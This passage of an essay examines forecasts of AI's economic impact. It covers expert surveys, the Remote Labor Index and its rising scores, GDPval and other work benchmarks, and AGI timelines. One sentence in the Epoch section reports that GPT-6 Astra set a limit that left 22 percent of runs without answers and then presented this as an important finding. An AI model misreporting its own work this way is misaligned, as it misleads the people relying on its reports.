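The survey results are evidence against a strong version of Cunningham's thesis, which holds that forecasters who agreed about AI would nearly agree about growth. All respondents read the same description of rapid AI progress, but the middle half of economists' growth forecasts for 2050 ranged from 3.0 to 4.5 percent, compared with 3.1 to 10 percent for AI experts. No group's median was close to the 18 percent growth in Korinek and Suh's model.

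### What else counts as disagreement about economics

The calculation counts all variation not due to the choice of scenario as disagreement about outcomes. Some of that disagreement has little to do with AI's economic effects, because economists also disagree about recessions, immigration and trade wars. About two-thirds of the 16.1 percent (10.5 points) comes from the combined slow and moderate scenario, where these other disagreements probably matter most.

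Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI. The middle half of the economists' probabilities for the slow scenario ranged from 17 to 60 percent, a much wider spread than for the rapid scenario. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the calculation counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. This isn't enough to support Cunningham's claim, though. The median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, so separating them would probably raise the share from disagreement about AI by 1 or 2 percentage points. Even if only the rapid scenario's 5.6 points counted as disagreement about economics, that would still be larger than the share from disagreement about AI.

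The problem is more serious for the 2050 results, because the scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not in the twenty years after. One economist might assume that progress stops in 2030, while another assumes that AGI arrives in 2035. Their growth forecasts would differ because they expect different AI, but the calculation would again count the difference as disagreement about economics. This could be one reason disagreement about participation within scenarios rises from 11.6 percent of the variance in 2030 to 39.7 percent in 2050.

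Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have read the same scenario differently. They think the effect was small, because most written explanations that departed from the scenarios did so in the same way, with faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This suggests that people had similar conditions in mind for 2030, but it is weaker evidence about what they assumed for the decades after.

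### Did economists picture the rapid scenario?

Some answers suggest that they didn't fully do so. Business and analytical jobs, which include most office work in finance, information and professional services, make up 20.4 percent of the labour force now. In the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast stays between 20 and 21 percent in both 2030 and 2050, although AI could by then do much of this work better than people and just as cheaply. They expect manufacturing, construction and mining to shrink from about 13 percent to 8 percent by 2050.

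Economists also ranked occupations by how they expected employment to change by 2030. The rapid scenario made no statistically significant difference to their rankings, which also had no visible relationship with how exposed each occupation is to language models. The samples were small because each person ranked only ten occupations. An economist who thought hard about the scenario could also give these answers if they expected very slow adoption. But the survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have kept forecasts too close to the past.

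The rapid scenario also falls short of AGI as Korinek and Suh define it, since AI surpasses people at most tasks but not all. Bottlenecks in the remaining tasks are a fair reason not to expect 18 percent growth. They are a weaker reason to expect only 3.5 percent in 2050, because in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula output can still rise more than 20-fold when people keep a tenth of all tasks. An economist who forecasts 3.5 percent must also assume very slow adoption, a long halt in AI progress, or some other limit on growth. Asking economists about each of these separately would show which ones they assume.

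### Later surveys

In February 2026 the institute put a shorter version of the questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers surveys every month. The panel's 54 economists gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20 percent, compared with 10 percent among economists in the main survey. For AI experts, the figures were 23 and 15 percent. The two surveys had different respondents, so the increase may not reflect a change of mind, but Karger and colleagues see it as early evidence that experts' timelines were getting shorter.

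The panel's economists nevertheless gave the same unconditional growth forecast for 2030, 2.5 percent, and a slightly lower one for the rapid scenario, 3.0 percent. This fits the variance calculation. If the rapid scenario adds about one point to growth, raising its probability by 10 percentage points adds only a tenth of a point to the overall forecast. The panel's 51 computer scientists expected 5.0 percent growth by 2030 in the rapid scenario, so the gap between economists and technical experts appeared here too.

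A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, pointed out that LEAP's scenario question asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, not how probable each scenario was. Someone certain that AI would end up on the border between the moderate and rapid scenarios could answer 50 percent for each. The institute changed the wording of its report in response. The main survey also asked people to predict a panel's judgement, though Karger and colleagues treat the answers as ordinary probabilities.

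A later wave, in April and May 2026, covered software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that AI would succeed at 80 percent of these tasks by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the public 2037. When the survey opened, the best models could reach 80 percent success only on tasks that take about an hour and a half. The median expert expected that length to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

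By late 2026 agents often completed software tasks that take a day or more, though not necessarily with 80 percent reliability. The slow scenario requires AI to handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a day, so AI is close to meeting its coding standard, if it hasn't already. Anthropic's best public model now matches professionals on about 41 percent of the projects in one test of real freelance work, which covers much more than software. The standard for robots that unload dishwashers in people's homes, at the cost and reliability the survey specifies, is harder to meet.

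For cognitive work, AI in 2026 already roughly matches the slow scenario for 2030. The economists gave a 38.6 percent chance that AI in 2030 would look most like that scenario, which now seems too high unless robots lag far behind or progress nearly stops. If they moved all of that probability to the moderate scenario but kept their views about what each level of AI would do, their overall growth forecast would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points.

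## The Remote Labor Index and the automation of whole projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests what AI delivers on freelance projects when nobody helps it. It is one of the few tests that measure this on work people paid for. Forecasters need this kind of evidence to judge whether AI is becoming a substitute for the person using it, which the trials of AI assistants couldn't show.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Most of them work at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, or at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. An agent gets the brief and files for a project and has to produce the finished work by itself. Most of the projects are ones that a client once paid a freelancer to do. The agent's score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

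### Choosing and judging the projects

Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They dropped categories that involve physical labour, teamwork, client contact or open-ended contracts, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also dropped most writing, because AI could already do much of it. Leaving out client contact probably makes the test easier for AI than freelance work as a whole, while leaving out writing makes it harder.

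They then recruited 358 experienced freelancers, who sold them examples of past work for an average of $41 each. After adding some from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects in 23 categories. One client, for instance, wanted five animations of a new set of earbuds, and another wanted three designs for a bathroom. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

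Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. If the freelancer's version has small flaws, evaluators allow the agent similar ones. They took 11 minutes on average and agreed with one another 94 percent of the time.

The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. These were mostly cheap projects, worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent of the total value. Across all the agents tested, evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the deliverables, missing parts in 36 percent, corrupted files in 18 percent and inconsistencies in 15 percent. Some deliverables had several of these faults. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, and in another project a house changed its appearance from one view to the next.

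A freelancer would notice many of these mistakes by opening the file. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to the agents' inability to check and fix their own work, especially in architecture and games, where checking requires operating visual software. The successes included advertisements, logos, interactive charts and sound effects for a retro video game.

### From 2.5 to 41 percent

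The best score has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also gives 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. No higher score has appeared since. A forecaster who looked only at the second-best model would think AI could do half as much as the best model can.

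Some of the rise comes from better testing conditions. The first agents had an hour per project and often lacked suitable software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised each draft as a demanding client would.

Better testing conditions can't explain most of the rise in Remote Labor Index scores. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent even after the testers extended the time limit and added software. In the mid-2026 tests, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent and Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent under similar conditions, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and GPT-5.5 had $50.

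The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It had tuned the judge to match human verdicts on older models, but the judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 percent, compared with 6.3 percent from human evaluators. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no textures. An evaluator has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this, and AI judges do that badly for the same reason that AI workers do.

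On the RLI, agents were no less likely to succeed at longer projects, which is hard to reconcile with forecasts based on the length of task that AI can complete. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a person, like transcribing music. Task length works reasonably well as a measure for software, but it doesn't show when AI will be able to do other remote work.

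### Four projects in ten

A score of 41 percent doesn't mean that 41 percent of freelancers will lose their work. Suppose a designer has ten projects, each of which takes 20 hours, and an agent can do four of them well enough for the client. If the designer knew which four, the total would fall from 200 hours to 120. But nobody knows until somebody looks. The designer has to run the agent on all ten, check every result and then do the six failures by hand. If each check takes two hours, that is 20 hours of checking and 120 of design, or 140 in all. The saving is 30 percent, which comes from a simple formula:

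$$\text{share of time saved} = \text{success rate} - \frac{\text{checking time}}{\text{project time}}$$

If checking took eight hours per project, the agent would save nothing. In the next table, checking time stays at two hours and the success rate varies.

| Projects the agent can do | Hours checking | Hours redoing failures | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 20 | 195 | 215 |
| 16% | 20 | 168 | 188 |
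| 40% | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| 90% | 20 | 20 | 40 |

At the launch score, trying the agent would have wasted the designer's time. The agent starts to help only above 10 percent, so steady improvement in AI could cause a rather sudden increase in the number of people who find it worth using. The table treats a failed attempt as worthless, although a half-finished design might still save a few hours. It also assumes the designer catches every mistake.

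The client could instead try the agent first and hire the designer only when it fails. The designer would then lose four projects in ten and get no benefit from the tool. But this only works if clients can judge the agent's work. The RLI's evaluators could compare it with a professional's finished version, but a real client couldn't and might well accept the attractive picture of the bathroom. Clients who can't judge the work will still need a professional, at least to check it.

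If every attempt by Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget, each success would have cost about $950, more than clients paid freelancers on average. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same spending would come to about $360 per success. These are upper limits, because the testers set the budget high enough for most attempts to finish within it.

Even if AI saves designers 30 percent of their hours, the number of designers would not necessarily fall by 30 percent. If lower prices led to 43 percent more projects, there would be as many hours of work as before. Firms may also change the jobs themselves. Lee (2026), in *Position*, expects they might need fewer people in some support functions and more to oversee AI and connect it to the rest of the business.

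### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

OpenAI's GDPval, like the RLI, has experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a quote for a medical equipment customer or writing a report on an insurance claim. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on 71 percent of GDPval tasks in early 2026. The same model scored 2.5 percent on the RLI.

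The main reason is probably the type of work. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and end in a document or spreadsheet. RLI projects mostly end in something to look at or listen to, because evaluators must be able to judge them in a web browser. AI has been much weaker with images, sound and 3D models than with text. Experts also invented the GDPval tasks for the test, whereas most RLI projects were real commissions. GDPval tasks are shorter, averaging seven hours compared with 29 for RLI projects, but this probably matters less, since length made little difference within the RLI.

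Newer tests differ in the same way. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, Opus 5.5 passes 43.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 percent, about twice their RLI scores. An economist estimating the share of work AI can do could therefore get very different answers from tests that are all presented as measures of valuable work.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose which fields to test by their share of GDP, as GDPval does. They expect AI's impact to be concentrated in a few fields, such as chip design and finance, because many other tasks don't justify paying for the best models. Testing those fields makes sense for tracking the best models, but it is less helpful for forecasting employment, since most people work in other fields.

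### What tests of separate tasks leave out

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) note in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* that GDPval's 44 occupations are fewer than 5 percent of those in O*NET. They built cheaper tests for all 1,016 occupations and estimated how much time a chatbot could save in each. They estimated that it could save workers substantial time on at least half of their tasks in 47 percent of occupations. But they used a language model in place of the worker, so their estimates are closer to GPT-4's exposure ratings than to a trial with real staff.

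Wan and colleagues studied what prevents larger savings. Apart from physical work, the main obstacles were privacy and companies' own software systems. A chatbot can't help with a patient's file if the hospital doesn't give it access. Tests like the RLI and GDPval don't measure these obstacles because their tasks include everything the agent needs.

The projects also come with a clear goal and, as Brand and Burnham note, allow no back-and-forth with the client. Each project starts afresh, so a high score doesn't show that an agent would get better at a job over time, or that anyone could leave it in charge of something for a year. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would mean that people delegate and check more work, not that whole professions disappear.

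Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, which is messier. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that an employee would have to meet. The paper counts this as failure, because a person would still have had to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November, and none met the employee standard either.

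Fable 5.1 did pass one task, making a basic chart. It could usually make an acceptable one at the first attempt, so Epoch removed the task from its test and now partly automates it in daily work. Forecasters should look for this kind of evidence. In the designer's case, even a perfect agent would save no more than 90 percent of the hours as long as the designer kept checking everything. AI becomes a substitute when people trust it enough to stop checking, and employers could report how often that happens.

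Benchmarks are starting to test AI agents on longer periods of responsibility. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents handle changing duties and follow an organisation's rules over a simulated nine-hour day, which is still short compared with how long people hold jobs. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent.

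### When researchers expect AGI

Several prominent forecasters expect AGI within about three years, though they don't all mean the same thing by it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its "AI 2027" scenario. All of the update's forecasters think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

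Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a lower standard, "minimal AGI", which is roughly AI that can do the cognitive things people typically can. He gives it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, an estimate that Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports is provisional. Hassabis, whose definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, expects AGI in two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026).

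The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Such estimates are very uncertain, as METR's estimate for Anthropic showed, and AI that speeds up research is still far from AI that beats experts at everything.

But the record of past forecasts is a reason to take early dates seriously. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

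Unlike the other forecasters, company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Legg and Hassabis are both company leaders, so their dates may also be a little early. Forecasters underestimated progress on mathematics problems, but a program can check the answers to those problems, so forecasters may not be underestimating progress on jobs with unclear goals.

### Whether language models could become AGI

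One argument that language models lack something essential is that their weights normally stay fixed after training. An agent can save notes about a customer or a project, but it doesn't build up skill from months of practice as a new employee does. Hassabis thinks this is one of the gaps that may need a further breakthrough. He also expects AGI within three years, so he evidently expects any such breakthrough to come soon.

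Hassabis has also suggested testing originality by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. Passing would show that a system could produce a new theory instead of recombining published ones. However, few employees could pass this test, so AI could fail it and still replace much of the workforce.

The reply is that language models keep acquiring abilities that critics thought they lacked, and that other software can make up for some of the abilities they still lack. The agents in the first RLI tests were bad at checking their work, and adding a second AI as a critic improved the results. As for originality, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. It also quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies how people use AI, calling the model "jagged AGI",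 a phrase that fits a system that can do original research but fails at some ordinary work.

The reply is strong on originality and reasonably good on checking, although an AI critic can miss the same mistakes as the agent it checks. It is weakest on learning, because an agent that relies on notes has to write down every small correction and find it again at the right moment. Notes may still be enough, and researchers could test this by giving an agent and a new employee the same job for six months and comparing how much each improves.
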